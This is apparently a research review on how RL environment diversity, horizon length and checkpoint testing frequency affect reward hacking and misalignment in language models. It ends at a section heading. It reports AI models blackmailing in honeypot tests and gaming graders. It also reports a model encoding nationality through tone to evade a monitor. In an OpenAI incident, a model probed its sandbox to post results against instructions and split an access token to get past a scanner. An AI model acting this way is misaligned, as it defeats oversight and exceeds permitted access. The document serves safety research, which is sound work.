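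Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best achievable reward. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret on the levels that expose it, so training concentrates on those levels. In grid-world experiments, this method worked better than sampling levels at random, though it sometimes still failed. It also requires correct rewards on the unusual levels, where a reward function is most likely to be wrong.

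Variety can also add goals without removing any. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Most learned to reach one object in the first stage of training and another in the second. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair. Agents were still drawn to features of the first object after the second stage, and agents trained on more distinct features pursued more objects.

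A likely reason is that each training maze in these runs contained only one object, so keeping an old preference never reduced reward. In CoinRun, where the coins were placed randomly, running right did reduce reward. When the two objects shared a colour or shape, swapping the training stages could also significantly change the final preferences, so a record of the dose is incomplete without the order of the environments.

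### Language models and varied environments

Most language-model experiments on the number of training environments measure ability. *RLVE* (2025) trained each of four models on nested sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, keeping the set-up otherwise the same. Every model did better on 50 held-out environments as the set grew. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) reports that a Llama model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems in four environments did better on unfamiliar mathematics than a copy trained on 25,000 real contest problems, although the source of the problems also differed. Such results give developers a strong reason to add environments, regardless of how this affects behaviour.

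Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers in tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this largely to gaps in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. To test the effect of variety, they trained a model built on Claude Sonnet 4's base model with several mixes of RL environments. The simplest mix contained harmful requests with little or no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The more varied mixes kept the same user messages but added more complex system prompts and descriptions of tools, though the tools were never useful for the task.

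They tracked the model on "honeypot" tests, which offer it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague. The model improved slightly but significantly faster with the varied environments. Keeping the users' messages fixed makes the experiment fairly well controlled. However, the honeypots also involve tools and detailed scenarios, so the added material may have helped because it resembled the tests rather than because it was diverse.

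Other experiments by the same group help to separate resemblance from wider improvement. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on example conversations and measured its average misalignment rate on the honeypots:

| Training data | Honeypot misalignment |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens close to the tests, with the model resisting temptation | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that discuss the ethical reasons | About 3% |
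| About 85 million tokens of the improved scenarios | About 1% |

Training on just 3 million tokens of very different data, conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, matched the best of these results. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment. But the quality of the answers mattered a great deal, since leaving out a step in which Claude rewrote them raised the misalignment rate to 19%.

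Training on scenarios close to a test can therefore make the test a poor measure of the response. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

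Training a model on more kinds of reward hacking can make it cheat more. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in that training rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Training on both, plus a third exploit based on answer length, had larger effects than training on any one of them. These experiments added more kinds of rewarded exploit, which is a different intervention from adding environments with sound rewards.

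Guard models check other models' outputs for misaligned behaviour. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that more diverse training data reliably helped them detect scheming but had little effect, or even a negative one, on some other tests.

### Two predictions about diversity

CoinRun suggests that diverse training environments make models safer, because an accidental proxy for the goal will fail in at least one of them. The toy model in *Physics of RL*, however, predicts that diversity makes reward-seeking more likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motives RL reinforces, gives an intuition for why. A model has no habit suited to a new training environment, but it can still earn reward there if it can work out what the grader rewards and act on that. RL therefore strengthens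 the general motive of doing what the grader rewards more than any habit specific to one environment.

Both predictions can be true at once. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 environments, five of which have flawed graders. A local trick that earns full reward in ten environments and nothing elsewhere averages 0.10. Doing every task as intended earns 1 in the 95 sound environments and, say, 0.4 in the flawed ones, for an average of 0.97. Pleasing the grader averages 1.00. Diversity eliminates the local trick, but pleasing the grader still earns 0.03 more than doing the tasks as intended, and that gap stays the same if the developer adds more environments with the same share of flaws.

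If every grader were sound, the gap would be zero and reward would favor neither motive. Trying to please the grader loses reward only through wasted effort or wrong guesses, so no training environment can penalize it the way randomly placed coins penalized running right. Removing flawed graders therefore takes away the advantage of reward-seeking but doesn't select against it.

Performance on new tasks cannot settle which effect dominates, since both accounts predict that it will rise. Other observations would be more informative:

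| Observation as diversity increases | If diversity mainly removes proxies | If it mainly favours pleasing the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Success on unfamiliar tasks | Rises | Rises |
| Changing the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards | Has little effect on its behaviour | Changes its behaviour more and more |
| Credibly offering reward for a harmful act | The model accepts no more often | The model accepts more often |
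| Adding new kinds of grader to the same tasks | Little change in reward-seeking | More reward-seeking |

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests how a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards affect its behavior. The researchers fine-tune a model on synthetic documents that make it believe the grader's preference conflicts with what users or developers want, then count how often it sides with the grader and how often with the users or developers. In gpt-oss-120b, training the model to hack rewards raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33% to 86%, which suggests that the method does detect reward-seeking. Reward-seeking also rose during an RL run of OpenAI's o3, but one run can't show whether environment diversity, steps or something else caused the rise.

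The results of offering a model reward for a harmful act, sometimes called an "honest test", are harder to interpret. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it expects developers to correct it afterwards. But a model that mainly aims to keep its influence after training might refuse so that it isn't exposed, so a refusal doesn't prove that the model's motives are good.

No published experiment appears to have applied either test to models that differ only in the diversity of their RL environments. The nested sets in *RLVE* would suit this well because they vary diversity across four levels and keep the rest of the set-up unchanged.

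### How to count diversity

The number of environments is the simplest measure, but it can be badly misleading, as CoinRun shows. If developers already suspect a particular proxy, they should measure the share of tasks on which following that proxy loses reward. This share corresponds to α in the theorem, but developers can't calculate it for a proxy they haven't thought of.

For reward-seeking, the variety of graders may matter more than the number of environments. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that developers might use only a handful of reward functions. A model could then earn the maximum reward by having a separate motive for each, such as passing tests or impressing a reward model, without a general interest in reward. On this view, hundreds of coding environments that are all graded by unit tests add little diversity.

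Developers could also discount environments that resemble one another. Survey statisticians use a formula for the effective number of answers when people in the same group tend to answer alike, and it carries over naturally:

effective number = n / ( 1 + (n − 1) · r )

Here n is the number of environments and r is their average similarity, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With r at 0.5, 100 environments count as about 2. With r at 0.05, they count as about 17, and adding more environments at that similarity could not raise the total above 20.

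Measuring r is difficult. In its more detailed simulations, *Physics of RL* places environments at points in an abstract space and makes transfer decrease with the distance between them. But measuring transfer between 100 real environments would take 100 separate training runs.

Human judgement is an easy but risky substitute. Brown and Young found that their agents generally relied more on an object's shape than on its colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in an agent trained to reach a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Language models can be just as sensitive to details that look minor. Eshuijs and colleagues found that changing the assigned role reversed the effect of model size. They also report that most standard safety benchmarks didn't predict which models RL would make misaligned, so similar benchmark scores don't prove that two environments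 have similar effects.

### Three meanings of "horizon"

Researchers use "horizon" for three quantities that can change independently:

| Meaning | Typical unit | How developers change it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task | Actions or tokens before scoring | Choose longer tasks or raise the cap |
| Length over which training optimises reward | Actions between a choice and the last reward that affects its score | Change the training method |
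| Length of task a model can complete | Time a skilled person would need | Train a more capable model |

The optimisation horizon is the least familiar of these. Many RL methods score an action by adding up the rewards that follow it, with a discount γ for each step of delay:

score = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.999 in CoinRun, so a reward 1,000 actions later still counted for 37% of its value. With γ = 0.9, a reward only 50 actions later would count for 0.5%, and with γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Developers can therefore lengthen a task without lengthening the optimisation horizon. But in GRPO with a single final score, the optimisation horizon is the same as the task length, because every token gets credit for the result.

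Longer episodes could change behaviour in two main ways. First, they spread credit over more actions, so a successful attempt can reinforce more useless or forbidden ones. This accidental reinforcement tends to average out over many attempts, but a fixed compute budget allows fewer attempts when each is longer. Second, longer episodes let training reinforce strategies whose early steps lead to reward only much later, such as weakening a check and then exploiting it.

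Longer tasks are usually harder as well, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that, in tests of five models in text games, the rate of reward hacking rose with difficulty for most models and games. When a model kept its memory from one game to the next, hacking tended to recur once it had started. The actions in a long episode are then not independent, so a per-action rate measured in short episodes may be too low for the actions that follow the first hack.

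### Limiting how far ahead training optimises

The best controlled evidence on horizon comes from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied reward hacks that take at least two steps, neither of which is enough alone. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on its own reward:

reward for an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

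The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The model can still learn to plan, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance. In each comparison, ordinary RL and MONA used the same tasks and rewards, so they differed only in how far back rewards were credited to earlier actions.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote unit tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary RL, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second step easy. Its training reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote better code.

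In the second test, the model rewrote each loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. In this artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The MONA model was unaffected by the swap and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

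The ordinary RL model learned this strategy in stages. It first found a hack that needed little coordination between the two steps, and later in training it found a better one that depended on that coordination. A long optimisation horizon made the second hack possible, but the model also needed enough training to find it.

The third test varied the horizon gradually. In a small grid world, an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and eventually push in both. Blocking the camera increased the total reward if the extra work took fewer than 100 steps, but the agent could learn this only if the optimisation horizon reached the second reward. With accurate approval, a horizon of one step produced the intended behaviour and longer horizons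 produced the hack. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, though the researchers could still find a setting that avoided the hack.

The source of the approval was crucial. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the result a frozen copy of the model got when it finished the task. The model went back to encoding nationality because actual outcomes were part of the reward again.

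These experiments show that the optimisation horizon can change behaviour while the length of the task stays the same. They provide less evidence about long tasks in language models, since both language-model tests had only two steps and the longer experiment used a simple grid. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as code that prints the expected test outputs. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to reduce performance somewhat, because a model can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise, and they did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

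### Coherence over long reasoning

MONA deals with systematic misbehaviour, but a model working on a long task may also just become erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of failure dominates as models reason and act for longer. They gave each model the same question many times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average behaviour, and variance is how much its behaviour differs between attempts. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. Suppose two models each pass half of a set of unit tests on average. Error-incoherence is 0 for the one that always fails the same half, and 0.5 for the one that passes each test half the time.

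In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, errors became more incoherent as reasoning and action sequences grew longer. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but longer attempts at the same question were also clearly more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

Length itself may not cause the incoherence. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt could instead be a sign that the model is struggling. The researchers also didn't train language models on tasks of different lengths, so the results describe longer attempts by already trained models, not a larger dose of long-horizon training.

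Larger models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures on long tasks will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for flawed rewards, which their tasks were meant to avoid. If the training objective is wrong, they expect systematic error to dominate as models improve. Incoherent failures can also be dangerous, since a model that cheats in a random half of its attempts would count as highly incoherent.

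### What OpenAI's long-running model did

The incidents that led OpenAI to pause its long-running model in 2026 look more purposeful. In one test, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. It had been told to post the results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them to a public GitHub repository. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then submitted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up on the GitHub submission.

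In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation software. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while its program ran, explaining that it was doing so to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable alone, so OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

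These cases are compatible with the results on incoherence, because Hägele and colleagues compared separate attempts at the same task, while OpenAI describes steps within one attempt. A model could pursue a bad plan consistently for an hour and choose a different plan on its next attempt. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which is a less purposeful problem. Training the new model to remember them helped it stay aligned for longer.

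OpenAI's account gives no rates and does not isolate the effect of horizon. The new model could complete longer tasks than earlier models could, and its training differed too. To separate these effects, researchers could train copies of one model on short and long versions of the same tasks, with equal compute, and test both copies in sessions of equal length. They would also need to give both copies the same freedom to act without approval.

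If a model needs an hour to escape its sandbox, a half-hour test will miss the escape, however often researchers repeat it. OpenAI now says that evaluations should match the length of real use. It built new evaluations from incidents it had observed, and found that improvements on them led to safer behaviour in deployment.

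## Small-scale checkpoint studies: sudden changes and how often to test

How often developers should run a test depends on how fast behaviour can change between checkpoints. Small fine-tuning runs take little enough compute that researchers can test a model at dozens or even hundreds of points. Most of these studies use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so their step counts poorly predict how many steps a similar change would take in RL. When Wang and colleagues plotted one run of each, misalignment appeared in far fewer steps under supervised fine-tuning than under RL.

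### Abrupt transitions

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues tried to produce emergent misalignment in the simplest possible setting. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Their smallest version was a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix, made up of only two vectors. One sets which inputs the adapter responds to, and the other sets the direction in which it pushes the model's internal activity. A single direction is far easier to track from step to step than billions of weights.

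*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarises Turner and colleagues' result as showing that models of different families and sizes learned the directions for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. The change appeared in both the adapter's weights and the model's behaviour. Turner and colleagues measured the behavioural change by strengthening the adapter and checking how misaligned the answers became. This exaggerates effects that might barely show in ordinary answers, so an ordinary test might not detect the change until some time after it happens in the weights.

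Arnold and Lörch (2025) found such a delay. In their runs, the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data push on the weights, peaked well before behaviour changed. Training software usually records this number already, so using it as a warning would take little extra work. But harmless data can also push hard on the weights, so a peak alone doesn't show that the training is causing harm.

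Ordinary tests can also show a sharp change. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and trained copies on secure code for comparison. They tested the open models about eight times per run of roughly 40 steps, using 240 prompts with three completions each. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters), the copy trained on insecure code was about as well aligned as the one trained on secure code until step 8, then quickly became much less aligned. By step 8 it had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill.

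In the seven open-model runs that became misaligned, the last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36. For two runs of Qwen3-235B that differed only in random seed, it was step 24 and step 12. A checkpoint counted as safe if its difference from the secure copy was not statistically significant, so with fewer samples the same runs would have looked safe for longer.

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping early, since the last safe checkpoints had on average 93% of the final coding skill. This worked much less well when they trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after only 39% of the progress on the task, and no checkpoint was both safe and close to full performance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also casts doubt on early stopping, since none of the 29 learning-rate schedules it tested on one model and dataset gave better alignment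 at an equal or lower training loss. This is compatible with the coding result, because loss can keep falling after a model has mostly mastered a task.

### Which traits appear first

If a mild problem reliably came before a serious one, developers could use it as a warning. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such an order in six training runs of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, using medical or mathematics data with no errors, mild errors or strong errors. They tested the model every two training steps, which gave 210 to 281 checkpoints per run. At each checkpoint, another model scored the Qwen model's answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (making up facts) and for malice.

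On flawed medical data, hallucination rose from step 2 and peaked near 95, while malice rose later and peaked near 40. On flawed mathematics data, hallucination passed 60 but malice stayed below 1. A developer who treated hallucination as a warning of malice would have gotten a false alarm from the mathematics data.

Park and colleagues report a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps, on medical data. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that malice began to rise at steps 14 to 16, after only seven or eight checkpoints. The longer figure may describe a later point on the curves, such as the peaks. The warning before malice first rose can have lasted only about 12 to 14 steps, and by step 20 the malice score in the run with strong errors was already 47. Someone testing every 20 steps would have first seen both problems in the same test.

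The order also seems to depend on the model and the measure. Schreiber and Goldstein tracked truthfulness alongside general alignment, and both declined in five of their runs on insecure code. In their tables, alignment declines first in three of these runs, truthfulness declines first in one, and both decline at the same checkpoint in the fifth. Their truthfulness test asks about common misconceptions, which is not quite the same as testing whether a model makes up facts. Wang and colleagues found that hallucination increases with any fine-tuning, harmless or not, so hallucination rates should be compared with those of a model trained on clean data.

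### Signals inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder to break this activity down into about 2.1 million separate features. One of these, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and strengthening it makes GPT-4o give malicious answers.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with varying shares of bad data. The toxic persona feature was clearly more active at 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was 0%. The score rose above zero only at 25% for bad health advice and at 75% for insecure code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and scored 0% on the same misalignment test.

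This is a warning at a low dose of bad data, not early in a run, because each point on the curve is a separate model at the end of its training. The model with 5% bad data never became measurably misaligned. The feature separated aligned from misaligned models perfectly, but this was not an independent test because the researchers had chosen the feature by comparing nine of the misaligned models.

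In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked at the weights instead. For each weight matrix, they found the main direction of the total change since the start of RL, and compared that direction at step 20 and step 80. A similarity of 1 means the direction stayed the same. In a clean run of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, the average similarity was about 0.8. In a run with a loophole, it was roughly 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1.

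However, the model was already exploiting the loophole almost fully by about step 50, so the comparison at step 80 came too late to be a warning. The researchers also didn't set an alarm threshold and test it on new runs. They did show that the direction of updates matters, since cheating took much longer to appear when they restricted updates to directions from a short period of clean training. In the strictest version, cheating had not taken over by step 400.

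In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough test of a warning based on a model's internal activity. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found directions in that activity for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every 10 training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activity had moved along each direction. A formula fitted to 48 earlier runs turned these seven measurements into a predicted misalignment rate, and a rate above 6% triggered the alarm.

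They then tried it on 36 new runs with datasets they had not used to build it. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones, and all 5 of those were in runs that later became dangerous. Two alarms that ignore the direction of the change in activity missed more of the dangerous checkpoints. One based on training loss missed 47%, and one based on the total size of the change missed 24%.

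Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, though, the alarm went off before behaviour crossed the threshold in only 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in 4. Nghiem and colleagues therefore describe it mainly as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioural test. It also needs recalibration for new conditions. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same type of monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint before they fitted it to data from that model, and 16% afterwards. They have not tested it on RL.

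| Signal | Early warning | Test on new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Yes on medical data, but a false alarm on mathematics | None |
| Toxic persona feature | At low shares of bad data, not shown over time | One cheating model |
| Direction of weight updates | None shown | None |
| Seven trait directions | 4 of 24 dangerous runs | 36 runs, then 24 more on a fourth dataset |

### How often to test

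Without a reliable early signal, developers have to test behaviour often enough to catch the rise itself. The simple selection equation, in which the log-odds of a behaviour rise by a fixed amount s per step, gives a rough interval. At s = 0.05, a behaviour goes from 5% to 50% in

( ln(0.50/0.50) − ln(0.05/0.95) ) / 0.05 = 2.94 / 0.05 ≈ 59 steps

Testing every 100 steps has a 41% chance of missing this window. In the worst case, one test shows 5% and the next shows 89%.

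Suppose a is the lowest rate that the test can reliably detect and b is the rate at which the developer wants to act. The longest safe interval is then

( ln( b/(1 − b) ) − ln( a/(1 − a) ) ) / s

If the test can detect 3% and the developer wants to act before 10%, the interval between tests is 26 steps at s = 0.05 and 128 steps at s = 0.01. Any single test can miss a real rise, so it would be safer to halve these intervals so that two tests fit between 3% and 10%.

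Behaviour can also disappear between tests. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. This removed almost all of the measured misalignment in 35 small steps. A model could therefore become misaligned and recover between two widely spaced tests, though the developer would probably care more about the final model.

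But s is unknown before the run and varies widely. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with a grader that gave a hidden bonus for one known quirk, such as praising its own answer. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. In five of them, use of the quirk then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. In the sixth, where the bonus required a rigid format, use took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, a slope of only 0.004.

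On each of the two datasets, exploitation began sooner in runs where the quirk had appeared more often in good answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation started. The selection equation would predict this, but the researchers found the pattern in the same six runs and did not use it to predict new ones.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predicted when cheating would begin in new runs by simulating RL on programming problems. They gave each problem a probability of a correct solution, a cheat, or anything else. At each step, the simulation samples attempts from these probabilities, then updates them using a rule fitted to real runs, in which the result on one problem can affect the others. Repeating the simulation gives a range of steps for the onset of cheating, which they define as the first step where at least half of attempts cheat.

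They fitted the rule to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset in 8 new training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11%. Estimating it from five real runs of the same set-up gave an error of 24%, which shows how much the onset varies between repeated runs. The amount of cheating before training was a poor predictor of the onset, since some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach it. Cheating also took over sooner when training went from easy problems to hard ones.

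A developer could use such a forecast to decide when to test most often. Once a model cheats on half of all attempts, it is far too late to act. At s = 0.05, the rate would pass 1% about 92 steps before it reached 50%, so frequent tests should begin at least that far ahead of the earliest likely onset. The forecast works only for kinds of cheating that developers already know how to detect. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva also used the same pool of problems for fitting and prediction.

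### How many samples to take

A test that finds no misbehaviour may just be too small. The chance of seeing at least one case of a 1% behaviour in n independent samples is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For this to reach 95%, n must be at least

ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, or 299 samples

Seeing one case doesn't show that the rate has changed. To tell a rate p₁ at one checkpoint from a rate p₂ at another, a standard approximation for the number of samples at each is

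n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). Distinguishing a rate of 1% from 3% takes about 770 samples per checkpoint, and distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300.

These numbers assume independent samples. Schreiber and Goldstein's 720 completions came from 240 prompts. If completions of the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the 720 would be equivalent to only about 360 independent samples under the formula that discounts similar environments. Adding prompts is therefore usually better than taking more samples of each.

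Compute is rarely a good reason to skip such tests. An RL run with 512 prompts per step and 16 attempts at each generates about 205,000 attempts in 25 steps. A test of 770 answers of similar length would add only 0.4% to that total. Tests in which the model works for hours with tools need much more compute, so developers may have to run them less often or use smaller samples.

They can also examine the attempts that training produces anyway, although these show behaviour only on the training tasks. Comparing the attempts over time helps. In the experiments with hidden bonuses, monitors that judged each step separately missed the problem in three of six runs. A language-model agent that compared early and late answers found it in all six and dated the onset to within 20 steps on average. However, the agent had the log of the whole run, so it was diagnosing the problem after the fact.

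### False alarms over many checkpoints

The more often developers test, the more false alarms they get. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent tests of a model that isn't changing have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one. Testing 281 checkpoints, as in the longest run by Park and colleagues, would produce about 14 false alarms on average. Tracking ten behaviours instead of one multiplies the expected number by ten.

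One solution is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each threshold would be 0.25%, and telling a 1% rate from a 3% rate would take about 1,460 samples per checkpoint instead of 770.

Repeating the test with fresh samples from the same saved checkpoint whenever an alarm goes off usually takes less compute. If both tests must raise an alarm for it to count, the chance of a false alarm over 20 checkpoints falls to about 5%, and most checkpoints need only one test. However, a real rise from 1% to 3% would trigger both tests only 64% of the time, so the second sample should be larger than the first.

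None of this helps if the baseline measurement of the starting model happens to include too few cases of a behaviour, because every later checkpoint is compared with it and will look worse. Developers need to measure the baseline only once, so they can use several thousand samples for it.

### Retesting triggers in safety frameworks

Some developers' safety frameworks have also set fixed triggers for retesting models. In 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for new evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) and every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework used a twofold increase. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

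Triggers like these are far too coarse to catch the changes described above. If RL used 20% as much compute as pretraining, as Epoch AI estimated for DeepSeek's R1, the whole RL stage would multiply total compute by only 1.2. Better methods would raise effective compute somewhat further, but a developer could easily finish the run without reaching even a twofold trigger. Testing every three months is also too infrequent. At ten minutes per step, three months covers about 13,000 steps, while the rise from 5% to 50% in the earlier example would take only ten hours.

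The companies chose these triggers to catch dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons, that they expected to grow with compute. More recent versions of their policies rely less on fixed numbers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, asks for strong arguments that a system is safe and says the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether it is. It also commits Anthropic to publishing Risk Reports that cover its models' propensities as well as their capabilities. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still focuses on capabilities that could cause severe harm.

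The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, gives each developer more discretion. Signatories choose their own trigger points for lighter evaluations during development, and can base them on time, training compute, stage of development or other measures. A developer could therefore set a trigger in RL steps, with an interval based on its own earlier runs. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company's existing practices fit the Code and California's law on frontier AI.

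OpenAI has since moved towards continuous checking. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and will revise the Preparedness Framework. For models at least as capable as its Sol model, OpenAI requires monitoring of all RL training that involves tools. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. It leaves no interval between tests for behaviour that occurs during training, but developers still need separate checkpoint tests for behaviour that appears only on other tasks.

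## Checkpoint records from production training runs

Developers have published few checkpoint tests of production runs, the large training runs that lead to released models. The most detailed test concerns o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, July 2026) reports tests of four checkpoints from an o3 RL run. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints differ from the released o3. Over the run, the model became more inclined to do what it believed the grader rewarded, even when it believed that users or OpenAI's leadership wanted something else.

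### How the researchers measured reward-seeking

A model that tries to please its grader can act just like one that tries to do the task. To distinguish the two, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not have been reliable, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. In one trial that did this, GPT-5.5 interpreted the difference between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred.

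The researchers instead used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented memos, news articles and papers that all treat some claim as true, so that the model absorbs the claim as background knowledge.

Most of the experiments concerned three choices of Python style that have no right answer: whether to build a list in one line or with a loop, put text in single or double quotes, and catch errors or let the program stop. For the first choice, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents in which OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to one-line lists, and a matching set in which users prefer loops. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on both sets, about 20 million tokens in total, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each wrote one-line lists. The documents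 described only what people or graders prefer and never showed a model acting on those preferences, because the copies could otherwise have learned the behaviour by imitation.

Let p₁ be the share of one-line lists from the copy trained to believe that the grader prefers them, and p₂ the share from the other copy. The measure is

gap = ln( p₁/(1 − p₁) ) − ln( p₂/(1 − p₂) )

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader rather than the users. Shares of 70% and 40% give a gap of 1.25 in log-odds. The researchers chose log-odds because a style that the model uses almost always, or almost never, has little room to move in percentage points. The drawback is that small differences near 0% or 100% produce large gaps. For example, shares of 99.5% and 98% give a gap of 1.40.

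An earlier version of the method failed because each document covered only one authority. The researchers had trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents in which EU law required one-line lists. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, and it wrote one-line lists. Similarly, a model whose goal is to serve users might adopt the grader's style because it infers that users like it too. Documents in which users and the grader prefer different styles rule out this explanation.

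The researchers then tested the method on three models they had trained, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. But on three other evaluations, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b had leaned that way more strongly, so the method still detected the direction of the training. Changes in the gap are therefore easier to trust than its absolute size, which may also reflect how persuasive the documents about each authority were.

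Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks provided a more independent test. gpt-oss-120b showed a large shift, and in Kimi K2.5 the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 2 to 15 percentage points. Redwood Research separately had the impression that Kimi had absorbed its training less deeply.

### What changed over the o3 run

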